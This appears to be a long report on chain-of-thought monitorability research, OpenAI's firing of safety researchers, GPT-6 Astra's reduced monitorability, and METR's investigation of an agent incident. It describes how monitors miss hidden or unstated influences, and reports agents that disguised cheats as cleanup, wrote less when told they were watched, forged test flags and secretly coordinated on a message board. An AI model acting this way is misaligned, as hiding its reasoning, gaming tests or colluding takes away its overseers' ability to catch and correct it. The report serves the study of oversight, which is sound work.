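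Koch made a more general case in a Fortune opinion piece on 12 October with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. The three, who say they have worked inside a leading AI company and help AI whistleblowers speak out, are also advocates. They pointed out that two days before the firings, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had signed a White House accord that included a commitment to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. In their view, OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. They concluded that a company under voluntary rules "shares only what it wants and hides the rest".

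The charge of hypocrisy is weaker than it seems, because a company can promise auditors access through approved channels and still forbid employees to open private ones. A bank, for example, lets auditors in but doesn't let every clerk send them customer files. Greenblatt's chats may also have been unrelated to any evaluation OpenAI had agreed to.

OpenAI's record of disclosing incidents gives Koch and the other two a better argument. They noted that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it. Outside investigators also revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki. Koch said OpenAI had kept at least one incident quiet for weeks, and Nolan wrote that it had reportedly known about the wiki for months. When official disclosure is this slow, outsiders depend more on informal contact with staff, and lose more if staff become afraid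 to talk. Nolan cautioned, though, that it was not clear that anything the three allegedly shared concerned those incidents.

The law probably offers the researchers little protection as whistleblowers. Nolan quoted Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an AI law and policy group, as saying that existing law protects California whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside their own company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. Bullock knew of no law covering disclosures to outside AI safety organisations, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He added that this did not make the firings right, and withheld judgement until more facts came out.

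Congressman Greg Casar wrote that OpenAI "looks like they're firing whistleblowers" and that he would send it a demand for transparency. The three researchers did not call themselves whistleblowers in their letter. A whistleblower usually reveals something an employer wants to keep hidden, whereas they maintain that they stayed within their jobs and that senior people knew about much of the work. If Korbak's account is right, the label doesn't help him much, because his best defence is that he was doing what OpenAI asked him to do.

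### Staff rules and later action

OpenAI could reduce the fear without reopening the three cases by giving employees the clear rules that the letter asked for. On 23 October, EconoTimes still described a dispute over how staff can work with outside evaluators. Its article mentions no new staff rules, lawsuit or board review, but it cannot show what OpenAI or the researchers did in the following six weeks. The Safety and Security Committee, which received the letter, would have been a natural body to ask for the investigation's findings.

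OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors cover how an assessor may publish something learned from staff. Employees also need to know what they may say to someone who has no such agreement. Judging by the alleged conduct, useful rules would have to cover whether staff may use Signal, who checks a document after its author has removed the sensitive parts, and what an employee should do after finding access that IT should have removed.

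## Experiments on whether a model's written reasoning shows what it is doing

In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including Wang and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, described the chain of thought as a valuable but incomplete record of how a model reasons. Controlled experiments since then suggest that a monitor reading the chain of thought can catch elaborate misbehaviour fairly well but often misses subtler influences on a model's choices.

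### Why hard tasks push reasoning into text

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, networks that produce each piece of text by passing information through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves only one way through the stack, which limits how many reasoning steps the model can take in a single pass. To reason for longer, it has to write down an intermediate result and read it back on the next pass. The chain of thought therefore works as a memory, like the paper someone uses to multiply two long numbers.

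A sophisticated cyberattack or a plan to secretly sabotage a company's code probably takes many such steps. If so, part of the planning would have to appear in the text, where a monitor might find it. In the position paper, Korbak and colleagues called this the necessity to think out loud, as distinct from a propensity to do so, which is only a habit. Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, but it is unclear how often they needed to write anything. A monitor can make use of the habit while it lasts, but a model might drop it if it detects that someone is reading.

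Even on a hard task, a model could write out the harmless part of the problem and work out the incriminating part internally. Some harmful acts also take very little thought. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, similarly states that monitoring works best against harms that require complex reasoning and is "not a silver bullet".

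### What could make the text less useful

If developers reward a model only for correct final answers, its written reasoning may drift away from plain English, because nothing in the reward encourages it to stay readable. If they also reward the reasoning for being short or inoffensive, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning while still behaving unacceptably. Rewards applied only to the answer can also change the reasoning, because the same network writes both. A new architecture could let a model carry out long chains of reasoning in internal numbers, without needing to write them down.

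In 2026 OpenAI found that it had accidentally tested one of these dangers by grading the chains of thought of several models during training. It reported no clear loss of monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Korbak co-wrote the full study. OpenAI showed a draft to outside researchers and revised it to address their most important criticisms, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar mistake at Anthropic, which exposed about 8% of one model's chains of thought to the reward. A small amount of accidental grading may therefore do little visible harm, but nobody has established how much is safe.

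The position paper was more flexible about such losses than the letter of October 2026, which set a flat limit on further decreases. Korbak and colleagues advised developers to weigh monitorability alongside other evidence when deciding whether to train or release a model. For example, they said a developer might be justified in using a training method that greatly improves a model's alignment but makes its reasoning slightly less readable. They also warned that firm commitments to preserve the chain of thought in its current form could get in the way of better safety methods.

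### How researchers score a monitor

Suppose a model completes 100 tasks and misbehaves in 20 of them. A monitor flags 16 of those 20 runs and 8 of the 80 honest ones. Its sensitivity, the share of misbehaving runs it flags, is 16/20, or 0.8. Its specificity, the share of honest runs it does not flag, is 72/80, or 0.9. Multiplying the two gives 0.72.

Researchers call the product of a monitor's sensitivity and specificity g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses this definition, following OpenAI's 2025 study *Monitoring Monitorability*. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because its specificity is 0, and one that flags nothing scores 0 because its sensitivity is 0. Flipping a coin would score about 0.25.

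*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) reports that OpenAI's study found an average of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 across its tests. That result was encouraging in 2025, but companies have since replaced the models tested.

Scoring is harder when the question is why a model did something, because the model might have chosen the same answer without the hint that a researcher planted. Researchers usually address this by running the model many times with the hint and many times without it. If it gives the hinted answer in 50% of runs with the hint and 40% of runs without, the hint accounts for at least a fifth of the hinted answers in the runs that included it, since (50 − 40)/50 = 0.2. A fair test then requires the monitor to detect the hint's influence in at least a fifth of those answers, rather than all of them.

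### When the model has to write

In August 2025, METR ran one of the most favourable tests, described in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. The researchers gave three models mathematics questions that the models could not solve on their own, along with clues to the answers. Some clues were obvious, while others were puzzles that the models could decipher only by writing out their reasoning. A model that got the right answer had almost certainly used the clue. Using the clue stood in for the kind of reasoning a safety team would want to catch.

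Among 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. A separate detector, run without information about whether a model had received a clue, identified clue use with 99.3% sensitivity and 96.2% specificity. Arav Dhoot, a research fellow, later replicated a related Google DeepMind result on 11 models from six families. The models followed simple hints without disclosing it at a rate well above the baseline, but seldom did so with hints that required computation.

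Korbak has used results like these to argue that researchers overstate the problem. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, he said they focus too much on tasks a model can do without its chain of thought, where the written reasoning can be mere performance. On this view, an experiment in which a model hides a trivial hint shows little about whether it could hide a complicated attack.

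That defence weakened in October 2026. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave small open models hard classification tasks, such as choosing among ten thyroid conditions from a patient's record. They selected cases that the model got right less than 1% of the time without written reasoning, so it could not have settled on the diagnosis first and justified it afterwards. Then they deleted one detail from the record, such as the patient's sex, and compared the results over at least a thousand runs.

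The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%, but the model almost never gave either as a reason. To calculate their score, Bürger and colleagues divide the share of correct answers in which the model cites a detail as a reason by the minimum share that the detail must have influenced, and cap the result at 1. With the invented figures above, a model that cited the detail in 1% of its answers would score 0.01/0.2, or 0.05. The patient's sex and the thyroxine entry both scored close to zero.

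The patient's sex and the thyroxine entry influenced the model's answer mostly during its reasoning, although the written reasoning didn't show this. To test whether these details affected the answer only at the very end, Bürger and colleagues added them after the model had settled on an answer. Added that late, the patient's sex had about 7% of its usual effect, and the thyroxine entry had 14%.

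These results are compatible with METR's. METR's models had to work through a puzzle step by step, whereas a patient's sex can influence many small judgements without ever being discussed. Bürger and colleagues suspect that a behaviour becomes monitorable once it needs enough consecutive steps devoted mainly to it. Their largest model had 31 billion parameters, and all the tasks were benign. A model would also get full marks if it named every detail in the record as influential. Even so, the fact that a task needs written reasoning no longer guarantees that the reasoning contains what the monitor is looking for.

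### Influences that nobody asked the model to hide

Many earlier tests told the model to do something in secret, or gave it a reason to. Such tests may be easier than they seem, because the model tends to repeat the instruction in its reasoning. Duzan and Stickland compared cases with and without such an instruction on seven models and four kinds of task. In one version, a user choosing a flight mentioned in passing that an airline had been criticised for its labour practices. In the matching version, the user told the model to act on that fact and hide that it had done so.

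When the instruction was explicit, the monitor caught 60% to 94% of the cases in which the model changed its behaviour. When there was only a passing remark, the detection rate fell by 41 to 46 percentage points in two of the four kinds of task and by 11 in a third, but stayed about the same in coding. The g-mean² scores for the unprompted versions were 0.16 on everyday choices, 0.49 on numerical ratings, 0.18 on multiple-choice questions and 0.81 on coding.

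The researchers told the monitor which influence to look for, which is help it would not have in real use. Detection on everyday choices fell from 16% to as low as 5% when a well-meant system prompt (standing instructions from a developer) told the model to concentrate on practical factors or to open its reasoning confidently, although the irrelevant remark still affected the choice. Detection rose from 12% to 51% when the model had to work through a long chain of facts to understand the remark. That supports the position paper's argument about necessity, but the monitor still missed about half the cases.

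For the three Claude models, the monitor could read only summaries of the reasoning, so it may have missed some cases because of what the summaries left out. All seven models are also old by the standards of late 2026. The comparison is still useful because each pair of tasks differed only in how the user influenced the model.

### Flawed rewards

AI companies use automatic checks to reward their models during much of training, and these checks contain mistakes. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) studied how such mistakes affect a model's written reasoning. They trained copies of three open models on the same tasks, some with a sound reward and some with a flawed one, and never graded the chain of thought. The table gives the results for the flawed reward, with ranges across the three models.

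| Task | What the user asked for | What the flawed reward favoured | Runs that cheated | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | An answer within a word limit | An answer over the limit | 100% | 0.08 to 0.31 |
| Judging | A fair comparison of two equally good answers | A higher mark for the answer from Google's Gemini | 93% to 100% | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Coding | A program that passes every test | A program that passes some tests and fails others | 59% to 67% | 0.00 to 0.27 |

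On average, the monitor flagged only 18% of the runs in which models cheated. In the writing task, models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote answers up to three times too long. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A stronger monitor helped only a little because the text often contained no sign of cheating.

The scores in the table are a version of g-mean² that Yan and Hewitt took from OpenAI's study. It is sensitivity, corrected for cheating that would also have happened under a sound reward, multiplied by the geometric mean of two specificities, one for the honest runs of the badly trained model and one for all runs of the well-trained model. The average was 0.13. Their other score, reward-intent g-mean², measures how well the monitor can tell which reward a model trained on, whether or not the model cheated in a given run. It is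 the share of all the badly trained model's runs that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of the well-trained model's runs that it doesn't flag, and it came to 0.17.

Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy. They had another model infer from the training record what the reward favoured, then repeated the training with that description in half of the prompts. The monitor then flagged 85% of the cheating, and the average scores rose to 0.37 and 0.59. The models still cheated in 79% of runs, down from 87%, but their written reasoning revealed it much more often. The remedy also produced false alarms about properly trained models, especially in the judging task.

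This experiment shows that the letter's limit would be hard to apply. Nobody in the experiment chose an unreadable architecture or trained a model to hide its thoughts. If OpenAI promised to avoid developments that reduce monitorability, it would also have to look for losses caused by mistakes in ordinary training, which it could find only by testing the trained model.

### Models that reason more internally

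The architectural danger described in the position paper has also become easier to study. A looped model passes information through some of its layers several times before it writes the next piece of text, so it can do more reasoning between words. Unconfirmed news reports have linked this design to GPT-6 Astra. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports tests of two small models that ran four, six or eight loops.

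More loops made the chain of thought harder to monitor on logic, science and engineering questions when the prompt pressed the model to conceal an influence or evade the monitor. Monitorability stayed fairly stable on the other five tasks. A monitor that saw only the models' actions did much worse overall than one that could read their reasoning. On a legal judgement task, the action-only score for the smaller model fell from 93% with four loops to 32% with eight. Written reasoning therefore still helps a monitor when models are looped, at least in models this small. But a developer could miss the drop in monitorability by testing only tasks where it stays stable, or by testing only without pressure.

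### Readable and faithful reasoning

A chain of thought is readable if a person can follow it, and faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. The payroll model that changed a test to make it pass could have written a clear paragraph about rounding errors, which would be readable but unfaithful. A model could also record its real reasoning in a private shorthand, which would be faithful but of little use to a human reader.

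Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out separate requirements that must all be met. A model must need its chain of thought for complex reasoning, and the text must be readable and faithful. A monitor must be able to detect harmful behaviour from the text, and do so better than it could from the model's actions alone. To measure readability, they recommend having a language model rate the text from 0 to 4, with its ratings calibrated against human ones. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) likewise separates legibility from coverage, which is whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer.

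Faithfulness is much harder to measure. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) notes that no gold-standard measure exists, because researchers do not know the model's true reasoning and so cannot compare the text with it. They rely on indirect signs, such as whether the text mentions something that demonstrably changed the answer, or whether altering the text changes the answer too. They can also look for contradictions, which does not require a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to logically opposite questions, with a different argument each time.

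Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful to a monitor. METR gives the example of a model that receives the clue "7 + 8 * 2", writes that it saw the multiplication in a dream, and then works out the answer. The dream story is false, but anyone who reads the text can see that something is wrong. METR distinguishes strict faithfulness, which requires the model to say it used the clue, from a relaxed standard, which the model can also meet by showing every major step. METR's detector caught about 99% of clue use even when the clues were so easy that the models didn't need to write about them.

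Written reasoning can also be connected to a model's computation without helping other models judge its work correctly. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on finding security flaws in code. Interfering with a pattern in its internal activity linked to identifying a flaw changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, against 5 to 11 for random patterns. This is modest evidence that the written step had something to do with the computation. Three other models then judged the analyses, with access to the code, the reasoning and the reference answer. They chose the right label 42% of the time, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have scored 53%.

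In one case, the model claimed that null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text in the C programming language, would make a program reserve too little memory. The jury unanimously accepted this. But the functions that measured and copied the text all stopped at the same null character, so the text could not overflow the reserved memory. The monitors could see the model's reasoning but were not good enough to spot the error.

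In another of Li and colleagues' tasks, a monitor correctly identified whether a hint had changed a model's answer, but a simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well. A monitor's high score is evidence for preserving the chain of thought only if a monitor that can't read the chain of thought does worse.

The OpenAI manager reportedly wants to check step by step how models reach a decision. If that requires a complete record of their reasoning, current methods cannot provide one. A more realistic aim would be a monitor that catches most dangerous plans, which could work even if the written reasoning left out many steps.

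### Rare behaviour in real use

In an experiment, the researchers know which runs contain the behaviour because they planted its cause, but nobody knows this in real use. If a monitor misses a case and no damage comes to light, the company will probably count the run as honest.

Planting the cause can also make the behaviour unnatural. The models METR tested often ignored clues, in some cases more than 85% of the time, so METR wrote an unusual prompt to make them use the clues reliably. The researchers worried that this prompt might also have made the models mention the clues more often. Specialists spent 119 hours looking for prompts that would make the reasoning less faithful or fool the detector, and METR says its results held up against modest efforts of this kind. The results are useful evidence about the models of 2025, but they do not cover a later model that is better at controlling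 what it writes.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI acknowledges that this awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural tests. If a model's chain of thought shows no misbehaviour during a test, the model could be honest, or it could be behaving well only because it thinks someone is checking.

Even a perfectly realistic test can miss rare behaviour. If researchers check 1,000 independent runs and find no sabotage, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a company whose agents complete ten million tasks a day would face about 30,000 cases daily. Researchers would need far larger samples to rule out behaviour that happens once in a million runs, and even that rate may be too high if the behaviour is a break-in at another company.

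False alarms also multiply. If 20 runs in a million were dangerous, rather than 20 in 100, the monitor that scored 0.72 would still catch 16 of them, but it would also flag about 100,000 honest runs, so only about one alarm in 6,250 would be real. The position paper points out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if the response is easy, such as having the model try the step again, but it would be unworkable if an engineer had to investigate every alarm.

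The monitoring system a company runs may also differ from the one it tested. It might use a cheaper model as the monitor, or skip some traffic. Davies and Bearman therefore want developers to disclose any material differences between the two systems.

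## How readable the reasoning of OpenAI's own models has been

When the research manager wrote that checking a model's reasoning was of the highest importance, OpenAI had recently reported that this was getting harder. In its *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the company acknowledged that Astra's monitorability had "decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol", the previous model. It also called preserving monitorability "a core goal" of its research, so it already held the manager's view when it released Astra.

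### How far monitorability fell

The measurements are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the company's safety tests of the new model. Most of the monitorability tests come from the suite that Guan, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability*. After each of Astra's runs, a separate monitoring model has to work out something specific about it, such as whether a planted hint changed Astra's answer, which theorems Astra relied on in a proof, or whether it cheated at coding.

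OpenAI tested the monitor on each run with only the chain of thought, with only the actions and outputs, and with everything. It scored the monitor with g-mean², the product of sensitivity and specificity. Longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, so OpenAI plotted the scores against the length of the chain of thought instead of giving one figure for the drop.

At most lengths, Astra scored lower than Sol when the monitor read only the chain of thought. It also scored lower when the monitor had access to everything, which matters more in practice because OpenAI's live monitoring system has the same access. Astra scored higher when the monitor saw only actions, but part of that gain is spurious. In one test, both models secretly leaked confidential figures, and Astra scored higher because it hid them less well.

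Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, and the gap mostly closed when it wrote at length. The gap did not close in two of the tests, where a change OpenAI had made to the task shifted Astra's answers but the chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason for them. Bürger and colleagues found much the same thing in small open models.

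Astra's wording was also a little more evasive than Sol's. When Astra cheated on impossible coding tasks, it often described the workaround as ordinary code cleanup, whereas Sol more openly described it as a way around the rules. OpenAI did not think this was necessarily deliberate concealment, but a misleading description can hide a problem from a monitor whether or not the model meant to mislead.

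### Control over the chain of thought

OpenAI also tests controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about its own chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. High controllability is a concern because a model that can change its reasoning on request might also change it to evade a monitor. In March 2026, Korbak, Carroll, Baker and other OpenAI researchers found controllability low enough that it was "unlikely to currently pose a major risk". They proposed the test as an early warning and said OpenAI would include it in future system cards. Astra's results were much worse six months later.

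| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed an instruction about its chain of thought (OpenAI's test, reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed an instruction about its chain of thought (UK AI Security Institute's test) | 48% | 93% |
| Difficulty of maths problems it solved half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate wrong answers that a monitor caught from the chain of thought, after OpenAI told the model to hide them | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

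Tokens are the pieces of text, often whole words, that a model reads and writes. The times in the third row show difficulty as roughly how long a skilled person would need. The UK institute warned that Astra's figure may be too high because the model might have seen some of the problems in training. The institute tested whether Astra had abilities that would help it evade a monitor, but not whether it could actually evade one.

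In one example of why controllability worries people, OpenAI asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about anything other than the question. Astra filled its chain of thought with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. That text would have given a monitor no information about how Astra reached its answer.

Astra sometimes became harder to monitor without being told to hide. OpenAI told it to attack a decoy system, and a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack. When OpenAI added a message saying that such a monitor was present, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught them all.

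Monitoring worked better on harder problems. OpenAI gave Astra maths problems to solve secretly while it worked on software, choosing ones it could solve only by writing out its reasoning. A monitor with the full record caught it every time. This supports the position paper's argument that a model has to think out loud when a task is hard enough. But Astra can do far more than Sol without thinking out loud, so fewer kinds of misbehaviour now require it to do so.

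The UK institute found that people could generally still understand Astra's raw reasoning, although it was more compressed and more of its phrases were unclear. It also found that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks, which is a separate problem for outsiders because they often get only the summaries.

### Why OpenAI released Astra anyway

OpenAI's justification was that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. This comparison is good evidence only if the flags are equally reliable for both models. OpenAI wrote that it judged misbehaviour here from the chain of thought, and Astra's chain of thought tends to contain less incriminating information. Astra's lower count could therefore partly reflect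 misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

Other results do not have this weakness. In a test that recorded whether the models attacked a decoy, Sol did so in 55.4% of runs at its highest effort and Astra never did. But Astra may have recognised the test. Apollo Research found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in about half of its samples at the highest effort, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in Apollo's own tests were not substantial evidence either way.

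The release was still consistent with the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, which advised developers to weigh monitorability alongside other evidence. OpenAI did that and published results that made Astra look bad. It also extended its monitoring to every external use of Astra that involves tools, at what it called "significant compute cost". Astra would have been much harder to defend under the stricter rule in the October letter.

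All these figures describe GPT-6 Astra in September. They cannot settle whether GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, is easier or harder to monitor.

### What caused the decline

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whom the letter quoted on the fragility of monitorability, admitted in early September that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to the AFP story that Noovo Info carried. He gave his fullest explanation on 6 September. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing", and he gave three reasons:

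- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and the use of tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges in training, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning itself alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

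From the start, OpenAI's policy had been to avoid training its models' reasoning to look presentable. Pachocki wrote that the company hid the chain of thought from users of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, mainly to remove any reason for such training. The company was trying to keep the reasoning monitorable, but it still became somewhat less so.

In the system card, OpenAI discounted two possible causes. It was "fairly confident" that it had put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought during training, and "quite confident" that changes to the architecture did not explain the rise in controllability. The second claim covers only Astra's ability to control its written reasoning, not its ability to manage without it.

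OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published on 10 November, found that better pretraining and "some architectural changes" improve a model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase controllability. A new architecture could therefore have made Astra harder to monitor even if OpenAI was right about controllability. The researchers called both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but inferred from the two together that models "will become harder to monitor" as they become more intelligent.

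Korbak co-wrote the study, with a note that he did the work while at OpenAI, and Pachocki was one of its advisers. OpenAI published it a month after firing Korbak, although its conclusions strengthened his case. That counts in favour of the company's claim that it takes the problem seriously.

### The Information's article on Astra

The suspicion about Astra's architecture came from The Information's article of 1 September, which reported that the model used recurrent depth, the looped design from the experiments above. According to Fortune (2026), this technique can reduce the computing power needed for each prompt, but part of the reasoning never appears in natural language.

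The report caused alarm before Astra was released. Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, warned that OpenAI was about to cross a safety red line and pointed out that better monitoring might have prevented the Hugging Face incident. On the day of the report, OpenAI promised in a blog post to deploy its new model with "additional chain-of-thought monitoring", Gizmodo reported.

Pachocki replied on 2 September that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", according to TNW (2026). He seems to have feared that other companies would copy an unreadable design because they believed OpenAI had one. He did not specify what he thought the article had got wrong. TNW also noted that OpenAI had not confirmed later reports that it had deliberately limited what people could see of Astra's reasoning in order to improve its capabilities.

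The fired researchers, Korbak and colleagues, were no more specific. In their letter, they referred to an article about "supposed new, less monitorable architectures" without confirming or denying that such architectures exist. They may have had little choice, since they were defending themselves against an accusation of mishandling secrets. The public evidence shows only that a news outlet reported recurrent depth in Astra, that OpenAI disputed the coverage in general terms, and that the company later found that some architectural changes help models reason without writing. OpenAI has not publicly connected that finding to Astra's design.

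### The perplexity data

On 22 November, OpenAI released figures that help show where the trend is heading. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the perplexity of the company's models over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the text has N tokens and the model gave the correct ones probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

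If a model gives every correct token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, the same as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. A text of two tokens with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/32 also has a perplexity of 8, because the formula uses the geometric mean of the probabilities, which is again 1/8. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 1.

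OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number. The figures below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), which summarizes Pachocki's post. The last column assumes natural logarithms, as in the formula.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | About 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | About 2.5 |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | About 0.76 | About 2.1 |
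| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | About 0.68 to 0.70 | About 2.0 |

OpenAI associates the steps with large changes in ability, though they look small. Progress accelerated steeply in 2026, overfeed.news reports. Pachocki thinks a similar burst of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as early as 2027.

He published the data to propose perplexity as a common measure that AI developers could use to compare their models and set shared safety standards, not as a measure of monitorability. He accepted that publishing it would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for releasing the data despite the real disadvantage to itself and called perplexity a good candidate for one such measure.

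A model with lower perplexity tends to be able to do more without written reasoning, which gives a monitor less to read. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected evidence of a strong relationship between perplexity and what a model can do without written reasoning, and urged all the leading companies to publish their own figures.

The second relationship is looser. A model that could solve a problem silently may still write out its working, as METR's models often did with easy clues. Monitorability can also fall while perplexity stays the same, since OpenAI found that reinforcement learning after pretraining can increase controllability. Much progress happens at that later stage. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that openly available models with the same perplexity gain ability over time at about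 52% of the speed of the best open models overall. A company could therefore stop improving its models' perplexity and still produce a model that is much harder to monitor.

### What OpenAI has committed to

Five weeks before the researchers' letter appeared, OpenAI made one promise that resembles their request. It wrote in the system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. This promise goes further than any of OpenAI's reported replies to the letter, and enforcing it could stop the release of a profitable model.

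OpenAI's promise is still considerably weaker than what the researchers asked for. They wanted no further decrease in monitorability for as long as safety depends on it, whereas OpenAI would allow some decrease and has not published the limit. The promise also covers monitoring in general, so OpenAI could let written reasoning become much less useful if it had a good enough substitute, such as a monitor that reads a model's internal activity. That is reasonable if the substitute works, and the researchers' wording also allows it, but OpenAI would decide whether it works.

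The company's other commitments are narrower or vaguer. In March, Korbak and colleagues described an ongoing commitment not to put direct training pressure on the chains of thought of its most advanced reasoning models. This is useful, but it restricts only how OpenAI trains those models, not which architectures it uses. Astra became less monitorable even though OpenAI believes it largely kept this commitment. In his September essay, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". He did not say what would make this necessary, though the pause OpenAI had announced by December suggests that he meant it.

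OpenAI has made proposals but has not announced a binding agreement with other companies on unmonitorable architectures. Pachocki wants safety requirements that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Balesni was working on a joint commitment when OpenAI fired him. The company's December proposal for a shared check on monitorability has no threshold yet.

OpenAI does at least have the means to set one. It has added results from its open-source monitorability tests to the system cards of several older models, so outsiders can follow the trend. It might also be fairly hard for a model to inflate its score on these tests. When OpenAI asked Astra to be more monitorable, its score did not improve, although Astra could lower its score on request. Apollo's planned work inside OpenAI, which Mowshowitz described, includes a more direct check of whether a monitor could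 detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert the company's safeguards.

OpenAI's November study raised a harder problem. If ordinary improvements in pretraining also make models harder to monitor, the letter's limit would apply to nearly every major new model until someone found a remedy or a substitute. The limit had looked narrower than a general pause because it seemed aimed mainly at unusual designs and training methods. If it also covered ordinary pretraining, a manager who fully agreed with the researchers would have to be willing to stop much of OpenAI's normal work on larger models, which the company has not promised to do for monitorability alone.

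## What OpenAI promised outside evaluators and what it has allowed

OpenAI has done more to meet the researchers' request about outside evaluators than their other requests. It let a small team investigate the Hugging Face incident in the summer of 2026, and in November it announced agreements with four organisations that would work inside the company. Both support its claim to welcome outside evaluation. But Sam Altman had promised evaluators access like an employee's, and the published terms give them much less.

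### METR's six days at OpenAI

Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, investigated the incident on site at OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a METR contractor. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt's Signal chats with some of the three fired employees later came up in OpenAI's leak inquiry.

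OpenAI first allowed the investigators two days, from 29 to 31 July. They noted gaps in the data in their draft reports, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August to fill them. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts, records of everything an agent did and wrote. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of a break-in. On the last visit it brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts, all with raw chains of thought.

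The team also got a copy of the message board the agents had used and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

The investigators' access was generous in some ways and restrictive in others. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each dataset. They also could not run the main model involved, an internal research model. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using the model too.

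### What METR found

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into software through a specified flaw and bring back a "flag", data that proves it got in. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken in the specified way. Agents that had unknowingly received impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found each other through Artifactory, a system that supplied them with software packages, and turned part of it into a message board.

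METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the tasks. They did not use this method because they expected the scoring system to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the simple cheat would have worked.

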